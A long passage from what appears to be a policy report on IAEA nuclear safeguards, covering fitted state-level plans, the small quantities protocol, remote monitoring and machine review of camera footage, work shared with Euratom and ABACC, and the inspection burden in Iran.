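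The members did not settle whether the secretariat needed their permission. Mayhew writes that when the board "takes note" of a document, people at the IAEA usually understand this as approval, and that a technical change like this one did not require approval anyway. Russia disagrees. Its Permanent Mission to the United Nations still demands a comprehensive report for the board's "consideration and decision", and treats the state-level approaches as provisional until the board decides. The EU supports the concept but has asked for more information about it.

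The secretariat kept writing and updating plans despite the dispute. By 2016 it had updated the plans of the 53 states that already had one, and in 2017 it wrote plans for 62 states. The number of states with both a comprehensive agreement and a plan reached 131 at the end of 2019, 133 at the end of 2022 and 135 in June 2024. According to the IAEA, those 135 states held 97% of the nuclear material in all states with comprehensive agreements.

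The total of 135 states overstates the change. Of these, 69 had a small quantities protocol, an arrangement for states with little or no nuclear material, so there was hardly anything to plan. None of the states with larger nuclear activities and only a comprehensive agreement were on the list, although the group they belong to took up a disproportionate share of the safeguards budget in 2014.

### The 2018 review and the work on consistency

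In 2018 the director general reported to the board on the experience so far. In Mayhew's summary, the lessons were mostly about consistency. The IAEA needed clearer procedures for path analysis, evaluation groups that worked more consistently, stronger internal supervision, and better tools for recording results.

Bytchkov and Cooley explained in *IAEA Safeguards System* that the result of a path analysis depended on each group's judgement of what a state could do and how long it would need to learn the rest. They also wrote that performance targets still had to be established, although Renis and colleagues had described such targets as part of the process four years earlier.

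Small differences in judgement can have large effects. In the invented state, suppose one team thinks that extracting the plutonium in the hot cells would take five months and another thinks it would take nine. The longer estimate extends the whole path from 21 months to 25, which moves it from near term to medium term, and the research reactor might get four visits instead of ten. The critics had warned of political bias, while the IAEA's own review pointed to a more ordinary weakness that could still have led to unequal treatment.

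Automating the ranking is one possible remedy. Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015), in *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA’s State-Level Concept*, modelled a hypothetical state as a network of steps and used software to rank every path through it. They then used game theory to find a stable combination of strategies for the state and the inspectors. They argued that this method treats states without discrimination. The same inputs always produce the same ranking, but people still have to estimate each state's capabilities.

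The IAEA worked on those estimates from 2019 to 2023. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, and from the European Commission helped it define a model secret plant with standard times for processing one SQ. They also specified the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build such a plant. The IAEA added the coverage goals and performance targets, and software to apply them, and finished the new procedure in 2024. By June 2025 it had used the procedure for 45 states, all with the broader conclusion.

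The IAEA says the results are now consistent and reproducible. Standard times should prevent two teams from disagreeing about the same hot cells. But there are still sharp cutoffs between the bands, so a month's difference in an estimate may change how closely inspectors watch a reactor. The standard times could also be wrong in the same direction for every state.

### Did it save inspectors' time?

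The secretariat expected the method to help it avoid unnecessary inspection. In 2013 the IAEA said that states with the broader conclusion generally needed less work in the field than under their earlier plans, but it gave no figures.

By 2025 the IAEA had more experience with these plans and reported that they had a "very limited impact" on the total number of field activities. In almost all of the 45 states, the expected yearly number stayed the same or fell, and in a few it rose slightly. The plans mainly changed where inspectors went within each state.

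This compares the revised procedure with the earlier plans, which already included the savings from integrated safeguards, so it can't show how much fitted plans have saved compared with uniform rules. The IAEA also said that the work had to stay within existing resources. If planners chose targets with the budget in mind, a flat number of inspections partly reflects that choice and is weak evidence that the method is efficient.

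The method adds work at headquarters. Teams write the path analyses, set the targets, update the plans and reassess what each state can do, and managers review the results. Every state under safeguards has an evaluation group, including those with almost nothing to inspect. If the groups spent an average of three person-months a year on each of 190 states, they would need about 48 person-years, equal to about a fifth of the 223 inspector-years available for field work in 2018.

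Fitted plans are responsible for only part of that. The IAEA has evaluated states as a whole since the mid-1990s, because it has to look for secret programmes regardless of how it plans its inspections. The extra work is in preparing the path analyses and plans, and it should take less time once each state has a plan and the software does more of the routine work.

The plans probably reduced fieldwork modestly in states with the broader conclusion and gave analysts in Vienna more work. Whether the total workload rose or fell is unknown. Bytchkov and Cooley noted in 2020 that nobody outside the secretariat had assessed how effective or efficient the plans were. To find out, the IAEA would have to compare inspection days and analysts' hours for the same states before and after they got a fitted plan. It could publish those figures for groups of states without revealing what it watches in any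 one of them.

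## Exempting small holders: the small quantities protocol

Of the 135 states with a fitted plan, 69 have a small quantities protocol. This protocol suspends most of the duties and checks in a comprehensive safeguards agreement for as long as the state has almost no nuclear material and no nuclear plants. The IAEA's board approved the first one in 1971, and the agency adopted a standard text in 1974. By mid-2025, 99 states had a protocol in operation, more than half of the 183 states with comprehensive agreements.

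### Who qualifies

The 1974 text set two conditions, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna. The state could not have any nuclear material in a "facility" (a place like a reactor or a fuel plant), and its total stock had to stay below limits already in the standard safeguards agreement.

| Material | Limit for the protocol | One SQ |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium, by uranium-235 content | 1 kg | 25 kg |
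| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium (0.5% uranium-235 or less) | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

The 1 kg limit applies to plutonium and enriched uranium together, and a state below it has far too little for a bomb. The limit for natural uranium is much looser, at 10 tonnes, which is a full SQ. But natural uranium can't be used in a bomb until it is enriched or irradiated in a reactor. Either step would require a facility, which would end the exemption. The quantity limits and the no-facility condition therefore depend on each other.

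A state with the protocol still had to keep accounts of its material and report imports and exports once a year. It also had to notify the IAEA before exceeding the limits and six months before putting material into a facility.

### What the exemption saves

Without the protocol, comprehensive agreements would still limit the IAEA to one routine inspection a year at each place with this little material. If it sent two inspectors to each of the 99 states once a year, and each trip took five days including travel, the trips would use 990 calendar-days, or about 7% of the 14,000 that inspectors spent in the field in 2023. That is the yearly fieldwork of about 20 inspectors, who would spend most of it travelling.

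The true saving is probably smaller, because many of these states have no nuclear material to inspect, and the IAEA still has to evaluate each state every year. In 2018, the IAEA estimated that more than thirty of its cheapest states cost €24,000 each per year. At that rate, all 99 would cost about €2.4 million a year, less than 2% of the verification budget.

The protocol exempts more than half of the states under comprehensive agreements, but it does almost nothing to offset the work created by the growth in nuclear material. Even if all 99 states held the maximum of everything in the table, they would have about 310 SQs between them, or 0.15% of the 2018 total. The exemption saves the fixed cost of travelling to a country and setting up inspections there, so it works best where a great many holders each have very little.

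The protocol may save governments more work than it saves the IAEA. Without it, a country with a few old radiation sources and no nuclear regulator would have to produce regular accounting reports and agree on detailed inspection arrangements for very little nuclear material.

### An exemption that nobody could check

The 1974 text suspended the state's duty to send an initial report listing all its nuclear material. It also suspended the IAEA's right to carry out inspections, including special inspections, which the agency can request when it doubts a state's information. The state decided for itself whether it was below the limits. Without the report or inspections, as VCDNP points out, the IAEA had no way to verify that the state qualified.

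The problem began even earlier, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US government programmes for Congress. The report found that the board had authorised protocols for 90 countries without having the IAEA check that any of them met the conditions. By July 2005, 76 of these protocols were in force, covering about 40% of the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. IAEA and US officials told GAO that this made it harder to detect secret nuclear activity, or shipments of nuclear material and equipment through these countries.

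The additional protocol solved only part of the problem. It gave inspectors some access to a country that had both protocols, but GAO noted that they still had no right to carry out ordinary inspections there. Inspectors could also learn something from satellite images and other countries' export reports, but a few kilograms of plutonium in a laboratory would not show up in a satellite image, and if it had been smuggled in, it would not appear in an export report either.

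Most of the 76 states had no nuclear industry and no prospect of one, but the IAEA could not tell where, if anywhere, that had changed. This does not mean that many of them were hiding anything.

### The 2005 revision

The IAEA's secretariat asked the board to stop approving small quantities protocols and to let it negotiate an end to the existing ones. At a minimum, it wanted the right to inspect and the protocol restricted to countries with no nuclear facilities. In September 2005 the board agreed that the old protocols were a weakness, but chose something close to the secretariat's minimum.

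The revised text restores the requirement for an initial report and the right to inspect. It also ends the exemption as soon as a state decides to build a facility, whereas under the old text a state could build a reactor and keep the protocol until just before loading the fuel.

These changes cost the IAEA very little, because it can still skip inspections in a state where nothing looks wrong and pays only for those it chooses to make.

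The board could only offer the new text, because each protocol is part of an agreement between the IAEA and one state. Each state with the old text had to accept the change in an exchange of letters.

| | July 2005 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols in force | 76 | 99 |
| Of which on the original text | 76 | 13 |
| Treaty members without a comprehensive agreement | 37 | 3 |

The total rose because most of the treaty members that lacked a comprehensive agreement in 2005 have since concluded one, and many of them were small enough to qualify for the protocol. Meanwhile, the number of states using the old text fell by about three a year. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023) shows that Antigua and Barbuda changed its protocol in 2012, Andorra in 2013 and Afghanistan in 2016. Andorra's agreement had entered into force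 in 2010 with the old text, which the board had found inadequate in 2005.

States had little reason to hurry to amend their small quantities protocols. Amending one meant writing a new report and possibly receiving a visit, with nothing in return, whereas governments that accepted integrated safeguards eventually got fewer inspections. A small foreign ministry with no nuclear industry to oversee was unlikely to treat the amendment as urgent.

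### Saudi Arabia

The board approved Saudi Arabia's agreement in June 2005, three months before it revised the protocol. The United States, the European Union and Australia asked the Saudi government to accept inspections anyway. According to press reports at the time, the Saudis replied that they would give the IAEA more information only if all the other states with the protocol did the same. This demand for equal treatment was fair in 2005, when dozens of other countries had the same terms and Saudi Arabia had no significant nuclear programme. Critics of fitted plans later made a similar demand. The agreement entered into force in 2009, still with the old text.

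By 2018 Saudi Arabia was building a small research reactor in Riyadh, designed by the Argentine company INVAP, and planning large power reactors. That year Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said on American television that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would do so too, as soon as possible.

Saudi Arabia could still keep its exemption, because a reactor without fuel contains no nuclear material. Under the revised text, it would have lost the exemption when it decided to build the reactor. The government announced in September 2023 that it would give up the protocol, and the IAEA lists Saudi Arabia among the states that did so in 2024. By then the agreement had been in force for more than 15 years, and construction of the reactor had begun about six years earlier.

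The country was exempt from inspection because it had declared so little material. This caused concern because the limit is based only on current stocks, and the country had large nuclear plans and a leader who had talked publicly about getting a bomb. The reactor itself was hardly a threat. At its planned power of about 30 kW, it would take centuries to produce 8 kg of plutonium, and inspecting it will not take much effort.

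Ending an exemption may still not give inspectors everything they need. Saudi Arabia had no additional protocol in force when it gave up its small quantities protocol, so the IAEA gained only its normal rights over declared material.

According to the IAEA, Bolivia also gave up its small quantities protocol in 2024. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, was building a research reactor there too.

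### The missing conclusions for 2024

For 2023 the IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 189 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International. For 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states but drew conclusions for only 175. The other 15 had small quantities protocols based on the original text.

The IAEA gave two reasons in its August 2025 report. The first was that the old text suspends the agency's right to verify and the requirement for an initial report, which makes it hard to reach a credible conclusion. The second was that a long time had passed since 2005, when the board first allowed states to change the text.

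The first reason had been just as true in 2005, yet the IAEA kept issuing conclusions for these states for nearly two decades. Either it had accepted weaker evidence for them than it should have, or it withheld the conclusions in 2024 partly to pressure them, and probably both. A conclusion that the agency would issue whether or not it could inspect carried little information, so withholding these conclusions made the remaining 175 more informative.

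In 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions for 136 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, but for only 31 of the 45 with a comprehensive agreement alone. So 14 of the 15 states without a conclusion had no additional protocol, and inspectors there could neither carry out ordinary inspections nor use complementary access.

The IAEA did issue conclusions for India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, as one of the 15 governments might reasonably point out. But those conclusions cover only the plants and material open to inspectors. In the 15 states, the IAEA had no list of the material and no right to go and look.

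It is too early to say whether the pressure is working. Six states amended or gave up the old protocol in the year to June 2025, about twice the long-run average, but much of that happened before the IAEA published its results for 2024. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (September 2025), Grossi again urged the remaining 13 states to change and reported that Grenada had decided to. In June 2026 the EU told the board that the IAEA still could not draw a conclusion for some states, but did not say how many. There were therefore at most 13, or 12 if Grenada had completed the change by then.

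### Noticing when a small holder grows

Exempting holders by size has little downside as long as they stay small and harmless. The inspectorate also needs a way to notice when that changes, and the old protocol relied almost entirely on the holder to report it.

Spot checks would address this without taking much of inspectors' time. If the IAEA visited a random tenth of the 99 states each year, on trips of the length assumed above, the visits would take about 100 calendar-days. That is two inspectors' yearly fieldwork, and a tenth of the time needed to visit all 99. A state that secretly exceeded the limits and stayed above them for five years would have a 41% chance of a visit in that time. Inspectors might still miss the material, but the state could no longer assume that nobody would come. The revised text gives the IAEA the right to make such visits but does not require it to use that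 right for spot checks.

How often inspectors check exempt holders should depend on how quickly those holders could exceed the limit. A country usually needs years to build a reactor, and the building is visible from space, so the IAEA can manage with occasional visits and a rule that ends the exemption when the country decides to build. If exempt holders could exceed the limit within a few months, inspectors would need much faster warning. This matters for the AI proposals that use thresholds of computing power.

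A limit on each holder does not limit how much several holders have in total. Nine states with 0.9 kg of plutonium each would all qualify for the protocol, but together they would have more than one SQ. This is a minor worry with governments, which rarely pool their plutonium. It would be more serious if one owner could divide its stock among several holders that looked independent.

The IAEA could also have avoided much of the delay after 2005 if the original protocols had expired after, say, ten years, because states would then have had to accept the current text to keep their exemption. The protocols had no end date, so governments that did nothing kept the old terms, and the IAEA was still trying to persuade the last of them to switch more than twenty years later.

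## Instruments, national authorities and regional inspectorates

Exempting countries that hold very little nuclear material saves inspectors trips. At larger plants, the IAEA has saved inspectors' time by using seals, cameras and detectors to monitor material between visits, and by having national and regional authorities keep the accounts and do some of the measuring. Both arrangements make the agency depend on equipment and people it does not fully control.

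### How instruments replace a second measurement

When seals and cameras let inspectors rely on an earlier measurement, the IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

Inspectors traditionally had to remove the standard metal seal and take it back to Vienna to check it for tampering. The IAEA is gradually replacing it with a seal that inspectors can check on the spot. Electronic seals, which send light through a fibre-optic loop around a container's lid, also record the time whenever someone breaks the loop.

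A camera has to take pictures often enough that nobody could move an item between one picture and the next. If it takes at least 40 minutes to move a cask of used fuel, a picture every ten minutes will show the move about four times. Radiation detectors record what a picture can't show, such as whether the cask was full. Two detectors along a passage also show which way the fuel went, because one reading rises before the other.

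If a monitoring device fails, the IAEA may have to remeasure everything the device was monitoring. This is very hard when the fuel is in a cask that nobody intends to reopen, so the agency often uses two different devices. Suppose a store has 1,000 casks, and each cask's seal has a 1% chance of failing in a year. Inspectors then lose track of about ten casks a year. If a second device also covers each cask and fails independently at the same rate, they lose track of about one cask every ten years. A power cut that disables both devices would remove this protection.

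Some instruments also keep the workload from growing in proportion to the number of items stored. A "laser curtain" detects anything that enters a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask inside it, and one curtain can protect a store whether it is half empty or full. The IAEA had installed these curtains at five facilities in four states by the end of 2024.

### Sending the data to Vienna

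At first, inspectors had to visit a plant to collect the recordings. In 1998 the IAEA began using remote data transmission, in which some instruments send their data directly to its offices. By 2022 it had access to about 1,790 data streams from 32 states. The instruments encrypt their data and add a digital signature, so an operator can't substitute old footage without the IAEA noticing.

Inspectors no longer have to travel to collect the data, and technicians can spot a failing instrument before it leaves a long gap in the data. The data also keep arriving when inspectors cannot travel, which helped the IAEA keep track of material during the COVID-19 pandemic and at Ukrainian plants during the war.

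In 2010 the IAEA estimated that remote monitoring had saved about 277 person-days of inspection (PDI). That is about what six inspectors do in the field in a year, or 2% of all inspectors' days in the field in 2018. The saving has probably grown as the agency has connected more instruments. In the year to June 2025, it approved routine remote transmission at light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates. It also plans to rely heavily on unattended instruments at a Japanese plant that will make fuel containing plutonium. GAO reported in 2024 that the agency was expanding remote monitoring to cope with the growth of nuclear power.

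### Why more data went with more inspection

In Gastelum's regression on the IAEA's yearly totals, each additional data stream was associated with about 2.5 more person-days of inspection (PDI) a year, when she had expected fewer. Cameras create far less work for inspectors than this implies. At that rate, the 1,790 streams of 2022 would have added almost 4,500 PDI, about a third of the days inspectors spent in the field in 2018.

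Gastelum suggested that inspectors used the time they saved for other necessary work in the field. This is likely in an agency with a flat budget and more work than it can do, because the number of PDI depends mostly on how many inspectors it can afford. An inspector who no longer needs to visit one plant will visit another. This explains why total PDI didn't fall, but it doesn't explain why the total rose.

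The rise may have come from where the IAEA puts its instruments. It has the most reason to install them where the workload is growing. A new reprocessing plant, for example, needs more cameras and more inspectors at the same time. Yearly worldwide totals can't separate the effect of the cameras from that of the plant.

The data were also inconsistent, because the IAEA reported the number of facilities with remote monitoring in some years and the number of states or individual systems in others. The estimate was not very robust either, since the variable dropped out of the simplest version of the model.

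The 277 PDI are therefore better evidence of what remote monitoring saves at a plant, although they come from an agency that wanted to show it was efficient. Neither figure measures the total work. If an analyst in Vienna spends as long reviewing footage as an inspector used to spend at the plant, PDI fall but the IAEA saves only the trip.

### Machine review of surveillance images

Reviewing footage takes a lot of time. If each of the IAEA's nearly 1,400 cameras took a picture every ten minutes, they would produce about 74 million pictures a year. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* reported that at some facilities, inspectors needed several person-days to review one month of video. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* identified power reactors and their dry stores as a particularly heavy burden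 because there are so many.

For a long time, inspectors used software that compared each picture with the one before and flagged any change, including passing workers, moving cranes and changes in the light. Inspectors had to look at all of these. The newer software uses deep learning, which means it learns to recognise particular objects from labelled examples. The IAEA trained it to find the casks that carry used fuel, so it can ignore passing workers.

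By June 2025 the IAEA had authorised this method at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It reported a "substantial reduction" in review time but gave no figure. If each of the seven needed two person-days for every month of video, reviewing their footage took 168 person-days a year. Even a large cut in that time would save less than remote monitoring did in 2010, but the IAEA has many more facilities where it could use the software.

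The best published result comes from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool, developed by the EU's own research service, that cuts the events people have to review by 98% "while still spotting everything that matters". If a set of cameras produces 5,000 events a month and an inspector spends a minute on each, the tool would reduce the monthly review from 83 hours to less than two.

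The 98% figure is easier to establish than the claim that the tool misses nothing. Developers can check whether the tool finds the ordinary cask movements that inspectors have already found, but they have hardly any footage of real diversions. Someone stealing fuel would also try to avoid anything that looked like an ordinary movement.

Inspectors could address this by checking a random sample of the events the software discards. Suppose a theft appears in four of the 4,900 discarded events. By the IAEA's sampling formula, an inspector would have to check 780 of them for a 50% chance of seeing it. Adding the 100 events the tool flags brings the total to 880, so the reduction in events to review falls from 98% to 82%. That is still a large reduction, and the inspector could check fewer events at places where a seal or a second detector would also reveal a theft.

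The IAEA still leaves the judgement to people. Its *Emerging Technologies Workshop*, a report on a January 2025 meeting with outside experts, concluded that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors" or recommend safeguards conclusions. AI is therefore likely to save hours of looking at pictures in which nothing happens, which takes most of the time.

### What the instruments cost

In mid-2025 the safeguards department had about 55,600 items of equipment, including laboratory and computer equipment as well as instruments at plants. They had cost more than €259 million. If they last ten years on average, replacing them costs the IAEA about €26 million a year, or 16% of its 2023 verification budget. The agency expects to need more money for replacements from the late 2020s than it has received in the past. Donors pay for much of the equipment, but it still needs technicians, spare parts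 and eventually replacement.

The equipment is reliable. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA counted fewer than one failure for every thousand uses of its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended detectors. It achieved this partly through duplicate parts and preventive maintenance, which also cost money.

Security is harder to measure. An operator spends months alone with an instrument but only a day or two with an inspector. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the IAEA's list of abilities for which it wants outside help, includes quickly detecting breaches of unattended systems. One of its examples is checking that nobody has tampered with the conduits protecting the cables. A forged signal could be worse than a broken camera, because the IAEA would keep trusting the signal.

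Most of these instruments also need the host country's electricity, a communications link and permission to operate, so its government can turn off remote monitoring. The IAEA would notice at once and could demand an explanation. But it would then need to send inspectors to replace the missing data, and the same government decides whether to give them visas.

### National accounting systems

The national authority that keeps a state's nuclear accounts usually also licenses the plants and sets rules for their measurements. When material enters or leaves a plant, the authority must report the change to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of that month. After each stocktaking, it sends the IAEA a balance and a list of what the operator found. Some authorities also have their own inspectors, who check the plants whether or not the IAEA is coming.

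The authorities' reports save the IAEA a great deal of work at more than a thousand places. How much they save depends on their quality. If an authority mixes up units or leaves out a shipment, IAEA staff have to find out whether the discrepancy is a clerical error or a theft.

The IAEA therefore spends money on training the people whose work it checks. In the year to June 2025 it trained more than 358 experts from 147 states and gave more intensive help to Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. By June 2025, 127 states were sending their reports through a secure website, which reduces manual handling.

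Comprehensive agreements require the IAEA to make full use of the national system, taking into account factors such as the national authority's independence from plant operators. But the authority is part of the government that might be making a bomb. Its work can help the IAEA guard against careless operators and insider theft, but it offers little protection against the state itself.

### Sharing inspections with Euratom

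A regional inspectorate answers to several governments, so one of them can't simply order it to ignore a violation. The Euratom treaty of 1957 gave the European Commission its own nuclear inspectors, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. They check civilian nuclear material throughout the EU, including in France, and the Commission can penalise companies that break the rules.

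When the IAEA began inspecting the non-nuclear-weapon states in Euratom, it and Euratom were both checking the same plants. They worked together to some extent from the start but duplicated a lot of work. In April 1992 they agreed on the New Partnership Approach. Its main principle was "one job, one person", meaning that if one inspector could do a task for both organisations, the other organisation would not send someone to repeat it. They also agreed to plan inspections together, use the same instruments and procedures, share laboratory work and training, and replace inspectors with equipment where possible.

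Suppose a stock check takes three people three days. If the IAEA and Euratom each send their own team, they use 18 person-days in total. A joint team of two Euratom inspectors and one from the IAEA does the check once, using nine person-days. This saves the IAEA six person-days and Euratom three.

Nobody seems to have systematically recorded the inspection days saved by the partnership or by the IAEA's other efficiency measures. The partnership shows why a large reduction in the IAEA's own inspection days is plausible, but that reduction would overstate the saving to the governments that pay for both inspectorates.

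The inspectorates could remove the duplication only once, but unlike the end of quarterly reactor visits, the partnership also has a lasting benefit. If the EU's nuclear industry doubled and the joint teams grew with it, Euratom would supply two of every three additional inspectors in the example. The EU would pay for them from its own budget, outside the IAEA's zero-growth limit and without having to agree to a matching increase for technical cooperation.

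The two organisations still share equipment and software. They jointly developed a program that combines data from different instruments, and in the year to June 2025 the IAEA authorised it for more than 20 additional facilities. They are also building a system to check used fuel almost in real time as it enters Finland's underground repository, where nobody will be able to measure it again once it is buried.

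Japan negotiated a safeguards agreement meant to match Euratom's special terms, even though its inspectorate was national. The demand for equal treatment was reasonable, but a national inspectorate doesn't provide the same protection against its own government as a regional one.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil had rival nuclear programmes and for years refused to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. In 1991 they set up a joint inspectorate in Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Later that year, the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which came into force in 1994.

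ABACC has a small permanent staff and borrows most of its inspectors from nuclear organisations in Argentina and Brazil. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. They know the technology well, and each country has a strong reason to find out if the other is cheating. The arrangement is also cheap, because ABACC doesn't need to employ all its inspectors full-time.

ABACC and the IAEA coordinate their inspections and share instruments. ABACC has also contributed a new way to sample uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive compound used in enrichment plants. The inspector absorbs a little of it in pellets, which are easier and safer to ship than a container of the compound. The IAEA was testing the method in three states in 2025.

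ABACC has only two members, so it could fail if both governments wanted the same thing, such as keeping outsiders away from their enrichment technology. Neither government has accepted an additional protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls, decided that countries seeking to import enrichment or reprocessing technology could temporarily use a regional arrangement like ABACC in place of the protocol. A partnership that saves inspectors' time can therefore also give its members a reason to refuse wider access.

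### Reaching an independent conclusion

The IAEA may use a partner's findings, but comprehensive agreements require it to verify them with its own independent measurements and observations. The 1992 partnership kept this rule, so each inspectorate had to be able to reach its own conclusion.

If a partner is dishonest, the chance of detection depends on how many measurements the IAEA makes itself. In the earlier example, an operator emptied four of 200 plutonium cans, and inspectors had to measure 32 for a 50% chance of finding at least one empty can. Suppose a partner measures all 32, and the IAEA repeats five of them at random. The chance of detection is still 50% if the partner is honest. But if the partner is helping the operator and reports every can as full, only the IAEA's five measurements can reveal an empty one, and the chance falls to about 10%.

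The IAEA can protect itself without repeating all of its partner's work. It can pick the 32 cans itself and have its own inspector watch the readings, which takes one person instead of three. It can test the partner's detector on a source of known strength and send some samples to laboratories that the partner doesn't control. If they share cameras, it can keep its own copy of the data and its own encryption keys. Each of these checks reduces the saving. The IAEA needs fewer of them when the partner is unlikely to help a state cheat, and inspectors from a dozen other countries are much less likely to do so than the state's own officials.

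A state can also leave its regional inspectorate. When the United Kingdom left Euratom, its nuclear regulator had to recruit and train safeguards inspectors and build a new accounting system to take over Euratom's work. Britain had more than three years to prepare and, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, is subject to few IAEA inspections. If a large non-nuclear-weapon state left at short notice, the IAEA would have to send more of its own inspectors while the new national authority learned the job.

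## Iran: how one state absorbed inspectors, then shut them out

In November 2013 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme while they negotiated a longer-term deal. The interim agreement took effect in January 2014, so the IAEA had about two months to prepare for a large increase in its work there, far less time than it needs to train a new inspector.

Before the interim agreement, inspectors waited weeks between visits to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. World Politics Review's *Responsible for Verifying Iran Nuclear Deal, IAEA Lacks Reliable Support* noted that the agreement would give them daily access. The final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed in July 2015 and took effect in January 2016. In return for sanctions relief, Iran agreed to give up about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and not to enrich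 above 3.67%.

### What the 2015 deal added

Iran agreed to apply the additional protocol provisionally and to accept checks that no other state had accepted. According to the IAEA (2016), these would give inspectors access to uranium mines and mills for 25 years and continuous surveillance of centrifuge manufacturing for 20.

A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers nuclear material, and a centrifuge contains none until someone feeds uranium into it, so inspectors don't normally count centrifuges as they leave the workshop. In Iran they now tracked the rotors (the tubes that spin) and the bellows (flexible joints in some designs). To equip a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have had to take these parts in view of the cameras or make more in a secret factory. The checks on mines made it harder to supply such a plant with uranium.

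Iran also made inspectors' work easier. It had previously barred some nationalities and sometimes denied visas, but the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that it now issued long-term visas and that 6 to 12 IAEA staff were in the country on any given day. That fits the IAEA's figure of around 3,000 person-days in the field each year, or about eight people a day, which was twice the 2013 level.

Iran accounted for more than a fifth of inspectors' field days worldwide but less than 2% of the places under safeguards. The deal limited its stock of low enriched uranium to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about a tenth of one significant quantity (SQ). The IAEA did all this work because of what Iran might do, under terms set by governments that wanted a deal.

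### Inspection days and cost

The most complete figures come from an Iranian government note that the IAEA circulated as *Comunicación de fecha 8 de junio de 2020* (2020). Iran wanted to show how much inspection it had accepted, but its count of 1,103 PDI for 2019 matches the one that *Iran Atomic Inspections Continued at a Record Pace Last Year* (Tirone, 2020) took from a confidential IAEA report. The PDI for the rest of the world are the worldwide totals minus Iran's.

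| Year | Inspections in Iran | PDI in Iran | PDI in all other states | Regular budget spent on Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 87 | 428 | 7,243 | €6.0 million |
| 2013 | 211 | 689 | 5,377 | €12.5 million |
| 2015 | 354 | 2,170 | 5,713 | €13.1 million |
| 2016 | 402 | 1,042 | 5,890 | €12.3 million |
| 2019 | 432 | 1,103 | 5,562 | €18.2 million |

Person-days of inspection (PDI) peaked under the interim agreement, then fell by half once the final deal took effect, even though the number of inspections rose. FDD (2017) warned against judging the deal by the number of inspections alone, and argued that some checks might have become less intrusive. But there was also less to inspect, because Iran had taken most of its centrifuges out of use. Some of the new monitoring probably also didn't count as inspection under the safeguards agreement, which would explain why days in the field stayed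 high while PDI fell.

The IAEA estimated that the deal would cost it €9.2 million a year, including €3.0 million for the additional protocol. Donors covered the whole amount for 2016, including inspectors' costs, which normally have to come from the regular budget. From 2017 the agency planned to move €5.2 million a year into the regular budget. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Vigorous Verification in Iran* (2016), the agency did not want its work in Iran to depend on individual donors' whims, and many members were unwilling to contribute.

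Verification in Iran therefore competed with work in other countries for money from the regular budget. Between 2015 and 2019, the IAEA's annual regular-budget spending on verification rose by €12.3 million, of which €5.1 million went to work in Iran. Spending on the rest of the world rose by 6%, about one percentage point more than prices.

### Where the staff came from

In 2016 the IAEA was setting up an Iran task force of 70 professionals, including 45 inspectors. GAO's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016) reported that the agency planned to move 18 experienced inspectors from other divisions and to hire and train more. The agency hoped to make up for any shortage elsewhere with remote monitoring and cost-free experts.

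Later figures are much higher. Stewart and Mayhew wrote in 2019 that the Iran office had more than 250 staff, and that the IAEA had moved most of them from other duties without permanently replacing them. In 2020, Tirone reported 269 "monitors and analysts", equal to nearly a third of the safeguards department's total staff in 2018.

They probably didn't all work only on Iran. In 2018 the IAEA spent about €154 million on verification, including voluntary contributions, with a department of 856 people. That is about €180,000 per person, including travel and equipment. At that rate, the €22 million it spent on Iran would cover just over 120 people. This estimate is rough because the agency doesn't assign all its costs to individual states, but the larger figures probably include many people who also covered other countries.

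The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Funding Inspections Under the Iran Deal* projected that the number of inspectors dedicated to Iran would triple, to between 130 and 150. That range referred to officials designated for Iran, many of whom may have spent most of the year elsewhere.

The inspection totals show little sign that the surge in Iran reduced inspections in other countries. Person-days of inspection (PDI) outside Iran fell by a quarter between 2010 and 2013, before the surge began, but were slightly higher in 2015 and 2019 than in 2013. The IAEA therefore added almost 1,500 PDI for Iran in two years without cutting inspection days elsewhere. At the 2018 rate of about 30 PDI per available inspector-year, that is a year's work for about 49 inspectors.

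The IAEA found some of the capacity by working its inspectors harder. According to a Carnegie Endowment article, inspectors in Iran averaged 110 days a year in the field, compared with 80 for inspectors generally. (The second figure is higher than the 50 days implied by the 2018 totals, perhaps because it leaves out managers and trainees.) The article also said that the IAEA was about 20 inspectors short worldwide, and that some member-state officials thought the quality of its judgements might already be suffering. They warned that the agency's routine reports would not reveal this.

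Both accounts can be true. If a division replaces an inspector who has fifteen years' experience with a recruit, it may report the same number of PDI while noticing less. But the only evidence that this happened is the opinion of unnamed officials, and nobody has shown that inspectors missed anything as a result.

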